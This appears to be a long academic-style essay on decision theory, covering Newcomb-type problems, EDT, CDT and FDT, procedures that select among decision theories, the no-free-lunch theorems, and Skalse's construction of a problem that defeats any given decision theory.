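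The reply implies that an EDT agent takes one box while it doesn't know its group, even though it can foresee that it would take both if it learned its group, whichever group that was. An evidentialist can accept this, since the choice stops being evidence about the money once the agent knows its group. But it is hard to see what the agent gains by acting on a correlation that it expects to disappear when it learns its group.

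Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, traces the disagreement to what one compares. If one compares acts and holds everything else fixed, taking both boxes does better. If one compares decision theories by how their followers fare, EDT usually does better in Newcomb's problem, though Greene denies that this vindicates it, because its success does not carry over to other problems. The designer of a selector compares procedures, but this does not favour EDT against Neal's statistical predictor. A new procedure does not change an agent's height or birthplace, so the forecast stays the same, and the agent wins $1,000 more if the new procedure takes both boxes.

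Instead of sending every Newcomb problem to EDT, the simple selector should therefore use EDT only when the forecast responds to the agent's own procedure, and CDT when the forecast is based on traits that the procedure cannot alter. A predictor's record of success doesn't show which kind of forecast it makes.

Neal thinks that a predictor can be nearly perfectly accurate only if it simulates the agent's thoughts. He relies on functionalism, the view that a mind is a pattern of processing, whatever physical material carries it out. On this view, the simulated agent is conscious and its experience is indistinguishable from the real person's, so Neal thinks the agent might be the simulation.

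Let s be the agent's confidence that it is the simulation, and suppose that it cares how much the real person wins. If it is the simulation, choosing one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real person's opaque box. If it is the real person, choosing one box forgoes $1,000. A CDT agent therefore takes one box if

s × 1,000,000 > (1 − s) × 1,000

which holds whenever s is greater than 1 in 1,001. With one simulation and one real person, s is a half, and taking one box is better by $499,500. Neal adds that if the predictor runs several somewhat unreliable simulations, the agent may do best by choosing at random.

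The argument's causal reasoning is sound, but its conclusion depends on both assumptions. If simulations are not conscious, an agent that is sure of its own consciousness knows it is the real person, and under CDT it should take both boxes. The predictor would be just as accurate, so the agent would usually find the opaque box empty. If the simulated chooser is conscious but indifferent to what happens to the real person, it has no reason to take one box either. An agent using FDT would take one box, as Neal recommends, without having to settle any question about consciousness.

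A single theory has a clear advantage when the agent is unsure what kind of problem it faces. Suppose an agent is 99% confident that the predictor uses statistics and 1% confident that it uses simulation. If a classifier reports only the more likely type, the agent takes both boxes. If the agent instead includes both possibilities in one CDT calculation, taking one box has an expected gain of 0.01 × $499,500, or $4,995, and an expected loss of 0.99 × $1,000, or $990, so it takes one box. It would do the same whenever the chance of simulation was above about 0.2%. A selector could imitate this by weighting possible mistakes by how serious they are, as some SAT selectors do, but most of the reasoning would then take place in the model.

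Changing the model to change an agent's choice can give the agent false beliefs. In the graph of Newcomb's problem, EDT and CDT agents agree on all the facts and still choose differently. Adding an arrow from the act to the prediction makes a CDT agent take one box, but the arrow is false and will mislead the agent elsewhere. If a stranger unexpectedly grabs the agent's hand and puts it on the opaque box alone, the agent will expect to find the million, though the stranger's action doesn't make that more likely. Switching decision theories would have changed the agent's choice without giving it a false belief. Uncertainty about how the predictor works therefore belongs in the model, and switching theories makes sense only if the disagreement remains once the model is right.

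### When the facts do not settle the choice

Easwaran responds to such disagreements with pluralism, the view that several points of intervention can matter to rationality and that they can conflict. In Newcomb's problem, the best act is to take both boxes, but the best rule to have is to take only one. Both evaluations can be correct, and on the pluralist view there is no further fact about which of them determines what is rational overall. Some consequentialists in ethics similarly judge acts, rules and characters separately, and accept that the best character will sometimes lead a person to act wrongly.

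On Easwaran's view, each of the separate evaluations may be definite, whereas Bales holds that the concept of rational permission is itself indeterminate. Someone facing the boxes could not use either view to decide what to do.

A modest rule would exclude an act if one theory ranks some alternative above it and the other theory ranks that alternative at least as high as the act. This can remove bad options from a long list, but it removes nothing in Newcomb's problem, because each theory ranks a different act highest.

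Under pluralism, a selector may classify a situation correctly and still not know which procedure to use. The designer can settle this by deciding what to evaluate. A designer who scores procedures by their average results, as in the earlier comparison of EDT and CDT, is treating the procedure as the relevant point of intervention.

### A problem whose type depends on the act

All of this assumes that a problem has a type before the agent responds to it. Nick Bostrom's meta-Newcomb problem (2001), which Spencer lists among the apparent counterexamples to CDT, violates that assumption. The boxes and prizes are the usual ones, but the predictor doesn't always move first. About half the time, the predictor forecasts the agent's choice and fills the opaque box or leaves it empty in advance. The rest of the time, the predictor waits to see the choice and then puts in the million only if the agent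 took that box alone. A metapredictor with an excellent record of forecasting both the agent and the predictor announces that either the agent will take both boxes and the predictor will move afterwards, or the agent will take one box and the predictor has already moved.

CDT recommends taking both boxes if the predictor has already moved, and taking one if the predictor is still waiting, because the choice will then cause the box to be full or empty. But an agent that expects to take one box can infer that the predictor has already moved, which gives it a reason to take both. Once it expects to take both, it can infer that the predictor is still waiting, which gives it a reason to take one.

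Let m be the agent's confidence that the predictor is waiting. Taking one box gains $999,000 if the predictor is waiting and loses $1,000 otherwise, so CDT favours one box when

m × 999,000 > (1 − m) × 1,000

or when m is above 0.001. Because the agent trusts the announcement, m is also its confidence that it will take both boxes. If it keeps revising its expectations, it can come to rest only when it is 99.9% confident of taking one box, and at that point the two acts look equally good. EDT has no such difficulty. Taking one box means that the predictor has already moved and was probably right, so with a 99% accurate predictor it is worth $990,000. Taking both means that the predictor will see this and leave the box empty, so it is worth $1,000.

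Suppose a selector's classifier has to label the problem either "already moved" or "waiting", and the selector uses CDT for both types. Neither label can be correct, because the agent takes both boxes if the label is "already moved" and one box if it is "waiting", and each choice makes the label that led to it false. If the selector instead uses EDT for problems labelled "already moved", the agent given that label takes one box and the label is true. Recognising the type is therefore part of deciding in this problem, because whether the classifier can be right depends on which procedure the selector attaches to each label.

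Causal graphs can remove some circularity of this kind. With transparent boxes, an agent could follow the rule of taking one box only if the million is missing, which would make any visible forecast of its act wrong. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* avoids this problem by making forecasts depend on the agent's rule instead of its act. The predictor decides whether to fill the box by forecasting what the agent would do on seeing it full.

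In the meta-Newcomb problem, a classifier can avoid the difficulty by treating the predictor's timing as an unknown state instead of a type. It can then check whether any act that CDT recommends would still be best if the agent expected to take it. Neither act would be, so the problem belongs to Spencer's class of unstable problems whatever the agent does. The classifier has to work through CDT's reasoning to find this out, much as a SAT selector runs a solver briefly to see how it behaves.

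### Whether any description is neutral

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, objects to the whole approach in a comment on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019). Philosophers usually give the agent a finished model of the world and ask which theory it should apply. Kosoy argues that a kind of model has meaning only together with a method for learning models of that kind. An agent has to form its belief about the predictor somehow, and how it learns affects what the arrows in its model represent.

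Kosoy's example is a Newcomb problem that the agent faces many times. A reinforcement learner, which repeats whatever has brought reward, learns to take one box because doing so has earned it more money. Like a CDT agent, it estimates the consequences of each act. But its learned model contains the arrow from act to prediction that was missing from the earlier graph, so it believes that taking one box makes the money appear.

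The termite letter is harder to learn from, because the house is sound whenever the agent pays. Kosoy proposes that the agent use incomplete models, which predict some things and leave others open, and follow the one that guarantees the best result. Say that termites strike 1% of the time and do $1,000,000 of damage. One model includes only the assumption that this rate holds whether or not the agent pays. Under that model, an agent that never pays is guaranteed to lose no more than $10,000 per round on average. In another model, paying on receipt of a letter prevents termites. This fits everything the agent has seen, but it leaves open whether a letter will come, so the agent could still lose the full $1,000,000. The agent therefore learns to refuse, as CDT recommends.

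One learning method thus gives EDT's answer in one problem and CDT's in the other, without the agent classifying either. If this worked generally, the agent would not need a selector of decision theories. Kosoy grants that it fails for the counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor tosses a coin, asks the agent for money on tails, and pays a prize on heads if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The prize depends on what the agent would have done in a situation that did not occur, and Kosoy doubts that an agent could learn this from observation unless it can commit in advance.

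Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, agrees that learning and deciding should be treated together but raises the case of an agent facing its last Newcomb problem. The agent has no later rounds to consider, so it will tend to take both boxes. A predictor that can foresee this will leave the opaque box empty, and the agent will do worse than one that reliably takes a single box. Kosoy expects a learner to settle on taking both boxes if a weak predictor analyses its code but ignores its past choices.

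Repetition also changes the problem. If the predictor learns from the agent's record, taking one box today helps cause a full box later, so the learner's causal arrow is partly correct. Neal excludes this by requiring that nobody's choice affects a later round. His participants know that the box is sealed because they understand how boxes work, not because they have played before. An agent with such general knowledge can often describe a problem in terms that both EDT and CDT accept.

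Kosoy's objection is strongest against an agent that has only the record of its own choices, because that record looks the same whether the act fills the box or someone filled it earlier after an accurate forecast. The agent could tell the two cases apart by sometimes letting a coin decide, provided the predictor cannot foresee the toss. When the coin decides, the contents will still match the choice if the act fills the box, but will match only about half the time if the filling depends on a forecast.

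## What the no-free-lunch theorems say about selectors

Recognising a problem's type helps an agent only if the type indicates which procedure will do well. The no-free-lunch theorems, a family of results in computer science, imply that no selector can avoid this requirement, however well designed. What the theorems imply for a selector depends on their assumptions, though people often cite them loosely as proof that nothing can be best at everything.

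### The theorem and its smallest case

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, studied algorithms that search for the best point of a function they cannot inspect. The function f gives each point in a finite set a value from a second finite set. An algorithm picks a point, evaluates it, and uses all the points and values seen so far to pick the next. It never evaluates the same point twice, and its score depends only on the values it finds.

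Let d be a sequence of m values, and let P(d | f, m, a) be the probability that algorithm a finds exactly that sequence in its first m evaluations of f. Wolpert and Macready proved that for any two algorithms a₁ and a₂,

Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

where the sum runs over every possible function from the points to the values. If all these functions are equally likely, every algorithm has the same average score. Someone looking for a maximum does no better on average by moving towards higher values than by moving towards lower ones, or by picking points at random.

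The smallest interesting case has two points, left and right, and two values, 0 and 1, which makes four functions. Algorithms can differ only in which point they evaluate first, because just one point remains after that.

| Value at left | Value at right | Found by looking left first | Found by looking right first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0, then 1 | 1, then 0 |
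| 1 | 0 | 1, then 0 | 0, then 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1, then 1 | 1, then 1 |

The last two columns contain the same four sequences in a different order, so any score that depends only on the sequence has the same average for both algorithms. For example, each algorithm finds a 1 at its first look in two of the four functions. An algorithm that tosses a coin to decide where to start also has the same average, because it is a mixture of the two. This proves the theorem for two points and two values.

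In larger spaces, it is also true that among the functions that fit what an algorithm has seen so far, every value is equally common at each point it has not visited. The next value therefore behaves like a fresh random draw, whichever point the algorithm picks. Wolpert and Macready's proof applies this reasoning to each evaluation in turn.

Two algorithms with the same average performance can carry different risks. Wolpert and Macready also give an example in which one algorithm beats another by a wide margin on one function and never loses by that margin on any other. The averages still match because the second algorithm makes up the difference with smaller wins. An agent that must avoid large losses could reasonably prefer the first.

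### A selector is also an algorithm

Suppose a selector evaluates a few points, computes features from their values, and then runs whichever procedure suits those features. The selector and the procedure together use the values found so far to pick the next point. This meets Wolpert and Macready's definition of an algorithm, so the theorem covers the combination.

The smallest example that gives a selector a choice has three points and two possible values, 0 and 1. The selector looks at the first point. If it finds a 0, it chooses a procedure that looks at the second point, and if it finds a 1, it chooses one that looks at the third. Of the eight possible functions, four have a 0 at the first point, and two of those have a 1 at the second. The other four have a 1 at the first point, and two of those have a 1 at the third. The selector's second look therefore finds a 1 in four of the eight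 functions, the same number as if it had always looked at the second point. A perfect selector would find a 1 in six of the eight, but no real selector can do better than four.

In practice, a selector can do worse than random search if the procedure it chooses starts from scratch and wastes evaluations on points already evaluated. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) shows that the theorem does not cover algorithms that revisit points. Wolpert and Macready avoid this issue by counting only distinct evaluations. They also leave out computing time, so their equality does not include the effort of classifying.

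They also proved a less familiar result about selectors. Two algorithms each search the same function for a while, and then a "choosing procedure" uses their findings to select which one to continue with. A sensible rule keeps the algorithm that has done better so far, and a perverse rule keeps the one that has done worse. Averaged over all pairs of algorithms that could have produced those findings, the two rules do equally well from then on. This holds for every function, so it doesn't depend on which problems are common in the real world.

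To justify trusting an algorithm's record, one must therefore assume something about how the algorithms in the portfolio relate to the problem, as well as something about the problems themselves. This is less alarming given that the average includes every conceivable algorithm, and most of them search in ways that no designer would consider. But Wolpert and Macready did not know for which portfolios the sensible rule would do better. They mention a related result about learning which suggests that the perverse rule often does better when the average covers only algorithms that suit the problems.

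### What the features have to contribute

Features can help when they carry information that the uniform average leaves out. In the case with two points, suppose each problem comes with a label that reads "left" or "right". When only one point has the value 1, the label names that point with probability r. When the two values are equal, a coin toss decides the label. A selector that starts at the point named on the label finds a 1 at its first look with probability

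1/4 + r/2

The quarter comes from the function with two 1s, where the selector always finds a 1. If r is 0.5, the label is useless and the selector finds a 1 half the time, like any other algorithm. It succeeds 65% of the time if r is 0.8 and 35% if r is 0.2.

The four functions are still equally common overall. But when r is 0.8, an agent that has read "left" should assign a probability of 0.4 to the function with its only 1 on the left and 0.1 to the one with its only 1 on the right. An average that weights the four functions equally no longer applies to that agent. The selector's whole advantage comes from the correlation between the label and the better starting point, and a selector that gets the direction of the correlation wrong loses by the same amount.

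Knowing that some correlation exists is therefore not enough. If r is as likely to be 0.2 as 0.8, following the label and doing the opposite do equally well on average. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) describes a general version of this result for all possible probability distributions over functions. An algorithm that does better than another on one set of distributions must do correspondingly worse on the rest. Wolpert and Macready conclude that structure in the world justifies choosing an algorithm only if the designer knows that structure and builds it into the algorithm.

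McDermott (2019), in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, disagrees with Wolpert and Macready because an algorithm's performance doesn't depend on what its user knows. This seems right about performance. A selector that follows a label with r at 0.8 succeeds 65% of the time even if its designer was guessing. But the designer had no good reason to expect that success rate, and Wolpert and Macready were writing about justification.

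### Which sets of problems the theorem covers

Later researchers found that all algorithms can have the same average performance even over sets much smaller than the set of all possible functions. This bears on the objection that nobody wants to solve all possible functions, most of which have no pattern. According to *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, when every function in a set is equally likely, all algorithms have the same average if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that whenever it contains a function, it also contains every function made by shuffling that function's values among the points.

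In the table above, the two functions with a single 1 form such a set. Removing the function whose only 1 is on the left leaves three functions that do not form such a set. Looking right first finds a 1 on the first look in two of those three functions, while looking left first does so in only one.

McDermott uses MAX-2-SAT, a relative of SAT, to show that the theorem can fail to apply to a realistic set of problems. Each clause joins two variables, or their negations, with "or", and an assignment scores one point for every clause it makes true. With three variables x, y and z, the formula "x or y" scores 0 on the two assignments where x and y are both false, and 1 on the other six. Those scores can be shuffled so that the two 0s fall where all three variables are false and where only x is false. No formula produces this pattern. Since the all-false assignment scores 0, the formula cannot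 contain a negation, and since the all-true assignment scores 1, it can have only one clause. But that clause would have to include y or z, so it would be true when only x is false.

The success of SAT selectors is therefore compatible with the theorem. *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold* argues that most practical classes of problems are probably not closed under permutation either. One algorithm can then be better than another, but this doesn't show which one. Assuming that real problems are simple doesn't show it either, because one can take a problem on which an algorithm does well and swap the values of the best and worst points. The new problem is hardly more complicated, but the algorithm that does well on it is one that searches near the worst points it has found.

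The theorem does not justify building a selector, although people sometimes use it to argue for one. McDermott points out that a single general-purpose algorithm could beat random search on vehicle routing, SAT and every other application anyone cares about, and do worse than random search only on functions nobody wants to solve. The case for a portfolio depends on evidence that its members do well on different problems, such as the results from the SAT competitions.

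### Justifying a selector relative to a model

Supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples how to label new ones, has its own no-free-lunch theorem. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates it with someone who predicts each morning whether the day's oatmeal will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 rules for basing each prediction on the days before. Each rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two in another three, and three in the remaining one.

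Some researchers infer that no learning algorithm is more justified than any other. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that giving all eight histories the same probability amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, since the first two days then carry no information about the third. They accept that an algorithm that takes only data as input must have a built-in bias. But many standard algorithms also take a model, the set of hypotheses the user thinks worth considering. One can reasonably require such an algorithm to do as well as possible relative to any model the user supplies, and learning theorists can prove that some algorithms meet this requirement and others don't.

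Cross-validation, one of the examples in the no-free-lunch literature, is itself a kind of selector. It compares several candidate methods on data held back from training and keeps the best, while anti-cross-validation keeps the worst. The two are equally good under a uniform average over all possible learning problems, but relative to a model, learning theory gives a reason to prefer cross-validation.

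Sterkenburg and Grünwald leave optimisation aside, but their distinction also applies to an agent that sorts decision problems into types. The agent's model is its list of types and its portfolio, and its data are its past results. The guarantee from Balcan and colleagues' bound is conditional in this way, because it assumes that new problems come from the same source as the training problems. A selector could assign the best procedure to each type and still do badly because the types group together problems that need different procedures. This kind of justification therefore answers the claim that all selectors are equally arbitrary, but the agent must still defend its choice of types.

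### Free lunches for choosing heuristics and for self-play

Hyper-heuristics search for a good heuristic instead of searching directly for a solution. Burke, Gendreau and colleagues (2013), in *Hyper-heuristics*, define them as methods that select or generate heuristics to solve search problems. They trace the idea to 1963, when Fisher and Thompson found that a random mixture of production scheduling rules did better than any of the rules alone, even though it chose between rules without using any information about the problem.

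Poli and Graff (2009), in *There Is a Free Lunch for Hyper-Heuristics, Genetic Programming and Computer Scientists*, prove that hyper-heuristics can differ in average performance in some practical situations. McDermott explains that testing a heuristic takes time, so a designer can use only a set of test problems that is small compared with the number of possible scores. Poli and Graff argue that under this condition, the problem of finding a good heuristic cannot be closed under permutation.

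For example, suppose a designer has ten heuristics and 1,000 test problems, and the heuristics all get different scores on each problem. Each problem provides one list of ten scores, so there are at most 1,000 different lists. This set of lists can't be closed under permutation, because it would then have to contain all 3,628,800 orderings of each list.

This removes one general argument against selectors but, as with MAX-2-SAT, it doesn't identify the better method. The condition also concerns the designer's test problems. A heuristic that does best on 1,000 tests may still do badly on the problems the agent meets later.

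Wolpert and Macready themselves found a different exception in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches*. In their setting, players practise against each other to train a champion, which then meets an opponent that makes the most damaging reply available. The champion's score depends on replies that may not have come up during practice, which breaks the theorems' assumption that a score depends only on the values found during the search. Without that assumption, some methods of practising are better than others on average.

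A game with two moves, A and B, shows the effect. The opponent has two possible replies to each move, and each combination of move and reply gives the champion 0 or 1, so there are 16 possible payoff functions. The champion can try two combinations before committing to a move, and it wins only if both replies to that move give 1. If it tries both replies to A, it can play A when both give 1 and B otherwise. It then wins whenever at least one move gives 1 against both replies, which happens in seven of the 16 functions. If it instead tries one reply to each move and plays a move that gave 1, it wins in only six. Across the 16 functions, both ways of practising find equally many 1s, but checking one move completely gives more useful information about the worst case.

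Wolpert and Macready give a similar reason for skipping some tests. A player that has tried every reply to one move can stop testing a second move once it finds a reply that gives a lower payoff than the first move's worst result. A method that skips those tests does better on average than one that runs them. An agent that wants a guarantee against hostile opponents may therefore have a reason to prefer one selector to another even when it knows nothing about which payoffs are likely. Wolpert and Macready find that the no-free-lunch result still holds where there is no champion, as in typical biological evolution.

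### Why every policy is Pareto optimal

One could try to compare policies by dominance instead of average performance. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal. AIXI is an idealised agent that maximises expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by prior probability. He regarded Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for an optimal agent.

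Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that every other policy meets the condition too. They take any policy and suppose that a second policy dominates it. The second policy can do better only if the two act differently after some history of actions and observations. Leike and Hutter then describe a "buddy environment" for the first policy, which reproduces the observations and rewards of that history up to the point where the policies differ. If the agent then does what the first policy would do, it receives the maximum reward of 1 at every later step. Otherwise, it receives 0 forever. The second policy does worse in this environment, so it does not dominate the first.

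A program for the buddy environment only has to store a finite history and one action, so the environment is computable even when the policy is not. A policy of never doing anything, for example, is Pareto optimal because some computable environment permanently punishes the first action. Every policy is Pareto optimal, so meeting this condition does not show that a policy is good. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) repeats the result for any class that contains the computable environments, and Leike and Hutter note that much smaller classes are enough, since the buddy environment needs only finitely many states.

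A selector therefore cannot dominate any of its members across all computable environments, as long as the two are different policies. Dominance can still be informative on a restricted list of problems. FDT's proponents score it as dominating EDT and CDT on the three original test cases, but if the list also included the problem with the mind reader who pays people disposed to take both boxes, FDT would no longer dominate CDT.

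Giving the environments different weights makes it possible to rank policies again, but the ranking depends on the weights. Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable policy, including one that does nothing, some choice of weights gives it nearly the highest possible score. They also describe a "dogmatic prior", which gives a high probability to an environment where an agent that departs from a particular policy gets no further reward. An agent with this prior follows the policy as long as it expects a reasonable reward from doing so, and so never learns that it could depart and still be rewarded.

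### What carries over to decision theories

Evidential and causal decision theorists disagree about how to evaluate acts, whereas the no-free-lunch theorem for optimisation concerns the search for a function's unknown values. In Newcomb's problem, the two sides agree on the facts and have no unknown values to find, so averaging over unknown functions cannot settle which side is right.

The theorem also assumes that the function does not respond to the algorithm. Wolpert and Macready extended it to functions that change during the search, but those changes also do not depend on which algorithm is running. A predictor that fills a box according to the agent's procedure violates this assumption. A similar symmetry would exist if every predictor that rewards people disposed to take one box had a counterpart that pays the same amount to people disposed to take two. Both dispositions would then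 have the same average payoff, but only because the two kinds of predictor had equal weight from the start.

People in online discussions sometimes cite the no-free-lunch theorems to argue that no decision theory can be best for every problem. One version compares decision theories to compression programs, none of which can shorten every possible file, although some do better than others on the files people actually have. This is only an analogy, and the person who offered it also noticed a flaw. A compression program fails on some files because there are fewer short files than long ones, but nothing comparable prevents a decision theory from giving the right answer to every problem, even if it takes a long time.

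The theorems do apply when an agent infers a problem's type from what it can observe. An agent might use the questions a predictor asked, or the equipment in the room, to tell whether the forecast depends on the agent's decision procedure. If every possible link between these features and the kind of predictor were equally likely, no classifier would do better than guessing.

Once the designer has chosen a score, matching a procedure to a known type can be a matter of arithmetic. If a predictor responds to the agent's procedure, the average winnings from each choice follow from the predictor's accuracy and the prizes. The agent still has to learn from experience how to recognise such predictors and how often it will meet them.

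## A decision problem built to defeat any given procedure

The no-free-lunch theorems average over all possible problems, including many that nobody would ever face, so they leave open whether one procedure could be best on every reasonable problem. Skalse (2021) argues in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* that none can be. For any decision theory, Skalse describes a choice between two boxes in which followers of some rival theory do at least as well, and often better. The same construction works against a selector.

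### Two boxes and a theory

Call the theory X. An agent may take only one of two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque, and before preparing it, the organiser works out what X permits in this problem. If X permits taking the opaque box, the organiser leaves it empty. Otherwise, the organiser puts $2,000 in it. The agent knows all of this.

Skalse assumes that X always permits at least one act, which leaves three cases.

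| What X permits | Opaque box | Follower of X gets | Rival theory Y takes | Follower of Y gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | Opaque box | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | Empty | $0 | Transparent box | $1,000 |
| Either box | Empty | $0 or $1,000 | Transparent box | $1,000 |

When X permits only one box, Y recommends the other, and Y's followers get $1,000 more than X's. When X permits both, a follower of X who takes the opaque box with probability p gets (1 − p) × $1,000 on average. This follower can match Y by always taking the transparent box, but X does not require this, so following X does not guarantee the best result.

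EDT falls into the first case. Suppose an undecided agent knows that it follows EDT and that the organiser built the boxes for EDT. Taking the opaque box would be evidence that EDT permits it, and therefore that the box is empty. The transparent box holds $1,000, so EDT permits only that one. The opaque box therefore holds $2,000, and a CDT agent that works this out will take it. FDT also loses in the problem built for it. An FDT agent reasons that the opaque box would be empty if its decision function chose it, so it takes the $1,000.

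CDT's advice is harder to pin down because it depends on p, which is now the agent's confidence that the opaque box is full. CDT permits only the opaque box when p is above 0.5, only the transparent box when p is below 0.5, and either box when p is exactly 0.5. An agent that works out what CDT permits at its current p learns what is in the opaque box, which changes what CDT permits. In the meta-Newcomb problem, a CDT agent could settle on one level of confidence, but no such level exists here. When a theory's advice depends on the agent's beliefs, Skalse specifies those beliefs in the problem. The organiser then works out what CDT permits for an agent with exactly those starting beliefs and fills the box accordingly.

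### Building the boxes for a selector

The organiser can treat a selector the same way, by running its classifier, portfolio and rule together to see which box it chooses. If a selector S takes the transparent box, the opaque box holds $2,000 and S gets $1,000.

The designer could respond by adding a type for "the boxes built for S" and linking it to the instruction to take the opaque box. The new selector, S+, gets $2,000 where S got $1,000. But the organiser can now build boxes for S+, which the added type doesn't cover. S+ handles them as an unfamiliar problem, and whichever box it takes, a rival can do at least as well. Skalse makes the same point about a refined theory that follows X everywhere except in the problem built for X. In the paper, this theory takes the opaque box in that problem, but under the stated rule that box is empty whenever X permits taking it, so the theory should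 take the transparent box. With either choice, the refined theory faces a new problem built for it.

Adding a broader type, "boxes built for whatever selector I am", doesn't help either. If the designer has the selector take the opaque box for this type, the organiser accounts for that instruction and leaves the box empty, so the agent gets nothing. A coin toss could also select the opaque box, so the organiser still leaves it empty and the agent averages $500. The best available instruction is to take the transparent box, which yields $1,000 but leaves $2,000 in the opaque one. Even a classifier that recognises the problem perfectly can't improve on this, because the contents depend on the selector's final output.

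A more elaborate selector could work out what the targeted procedure permits and then take the better box. This works when the boxes were built to defeat any of many other procedures. But when they were built to defeat the selector itself, taking the better box would require it to take a box other than the one it takes. A program written this way would call itself forever unless its designer added an exception, and the exception could earn at most $1,000.

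The loss can be much larger than $1,000. In a version from an online discussion, the organiser puts $1,000,000 in whichever of ten boxes X is least likely to take, choosing the lowest-numbered box if there is a tie. X does best by picking each box with equal probability, which gives it a 10% chance of getting the money. But all ten boxes are then tied, so the money is in box 1, and a rival that works this out wins every time.

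### Whether the test is fair

A decision problem can defeat any theory by punishing people for following it, but this shows nothing about how good the theory is. Greene compares it to poisoning every patient who receives a flu treatment and then finding that a placebo works better. His success-first standard judges decision theories by their average results, much as a medical trial judges drugs, so he needs to specify which tests count. He requires agents to have accurate beliefs and unlimited time to think. He also requires tests to be "theory-extensional", meaning that the conditions for reward do not refer to the theory the agent uses.

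The two boxes seem to meet the last condition. The organiser consults X but doesn't need to know whether the agent follows it, and everyone who takes the same box gets the same amount. Skalse adds that the problem is winnable, since one of the available acts is better than the one X recommends. The organiser also only has to compute what X permits, not forecast what people will do, and that computation must be possible if anyone is to use X.

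The requirement of accurate beliefs is more awkward because it affects CDT and FDT differently. A CDT agent cannot have accurate beliefs about the box built for CDT, because whatever confidence it starts with, following CDT's advice makes that confidence wrong. An FDT agent can have accurate beliefs about the box built for FDT. It may know that the opaque box holds $2,000 and still take the transparent one, just as it leaves the visible $1,000 behind when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. Greene's conditions would therefore excuse CDT from the problem built to defeat it, but they would not excuse FDT from the corresponding problem.

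Yudkowsky and Soares grant that no theory can beat all others in every setting, but suggest that FDT may match or beat its rivals in every fair problem. They informally call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does in it. The problem with the boxes built for FDT appears fair by this definition, and FDT loses. In a footnote, they discuss a similar game that punishes anyone who acts the same way as a copy of an FDT agent. They consider this game unfair to FDT, and propose comparing an FDT agent in it with a CDT agent in a game that punishes acting like a copy of a CDT agent. They do not know how to find such matching problems in general.

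It is easy to match each theory with the two boxes built for it. No agent can then earn more than $1,000, and agents who follow EDT or FDT earn that much. But the contents then depend on which theory the agent follows, which Greene's condition forbids. Fairness could mean treating the theories symmetrically or giving every agent the same boxes, and these two ideas of fairness lead to different verdicts on FDT.

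In *Timeless Decision Theory*, an earlier statement of ideas behind FDT, Yudkowsky (2010) tries to identify a class of problems on which one agent is certain to do best. In these "decision-determined" problems, the outcome depends only on the kind of decision the agent makes, either through the act itself or through a prediction of it, so any two agents that make the same decision face the same prospects. Yudkowsky imagines an agent called Gloria who knows the consequences of each decision and picks the best, so no other agent can systematically do better.

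The organiser could build boxes for Gloria too. She cannot know that taking the opaque box would bring $2,000, because she would then take it, and the organiser would have left it empty. She therefore lacks the knowledge that makes her optimal. If the opaque box is instead described as worth nothing to Gloria and $2,000 to everyone else, two agents can make the same decision and get different results. The problem is then not decision-determined, so it lies outside her class. The guarantee does not apply under either description.

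Greene suspected that no theory would perform best in every appropriate test. His standard does not require such a theory, because it ranks theories relative to the tests under study. A designer can likewise judge a selector by the problems it is likely to face, and give little weight to boxes like these if nobody is likely to build them.

### What makes two problems the same

Another reply is that the followers of X and Y face different problems, even though the boxes are the same. If they know which theories they follow, they draw different conclusions from their own acts. A follower of X who takes the opaque box learns that X permits taking it and that the box is empty, while a follower of Y who takes it learns neither of these things. If the two face different problems, Y's higher winnings don't show that Y does better than X on the same problem.

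Skalse separates three senses in which two situations can be equivalent:

- They are *physically equivalent* if they have the same possible states and acts, and the acts have the same consequences with the same value.
- They are *experientially equivalent* if the agents observe the same things before choosing.
- They are *epistemically equivalent* if the agents assign the same probability to every proposition when they choose.

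Agents in physically equivalent situations usually see the same things, and agents who see the same things usually have the same beliefs. In the problem with the two boxes, the followers of X and Y are in physically and experientially equivalent situations but have different beliefs. The reply therefore works only if a fair comparison requires epistemic equivalence.

That requirement can rule out comparing EDT and CDT in Newcomb's problem. Suppose an EDT agent and a CDT agent each know their own theory and can foresee their own choice. With a 99% accurate predictor, the EDT agent is 99% confident that the opaque box is full, while the CDT agent is only 1% confident. They are not epistemically equivalent, so their average winnings of $990,000 and $11,000 would not count as results on the same problem. If neither agent could foresee its choice, the comparison might stand, and it would be odd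 if gaining that self-knowledge made their results incomparable.

Insisting on epistemic equivalence is an especially serious problem for someone designing a selector. The selector sends some Newcomb problems to EDT because EDT earns more on them than CDT does, and the designer would have to give up that comparison whenever the agents know their own theories. It seems more sensible to count what a procedure lets its user know as part of its performance, and to accept that X does worse with these boxes.

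### Choosing rightly and earning less

A lottery ticket can win even though buying it was a bad decision. One could similarly say that X gives the right advice about the boxes even though its followers earn less. Skalse notes that the comparison is imperfect, because nobody can work out in advance that a ticket will win, whereas the agent's information about the boxes logically determines what is in them. Still, there is a good case for X to recommend the transparent box, because its followers then get $1,000, and they get nothing if it recommends the opaque box.

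But it would be strange to say that a follower of Y makes a mistake by taking the $2,000. The right act would then depend on which theory the agent follows, even when the boxes and observations are identical. Skalse does not see how to make this precise and suspects it amounts to saying that the two agents face different problems.

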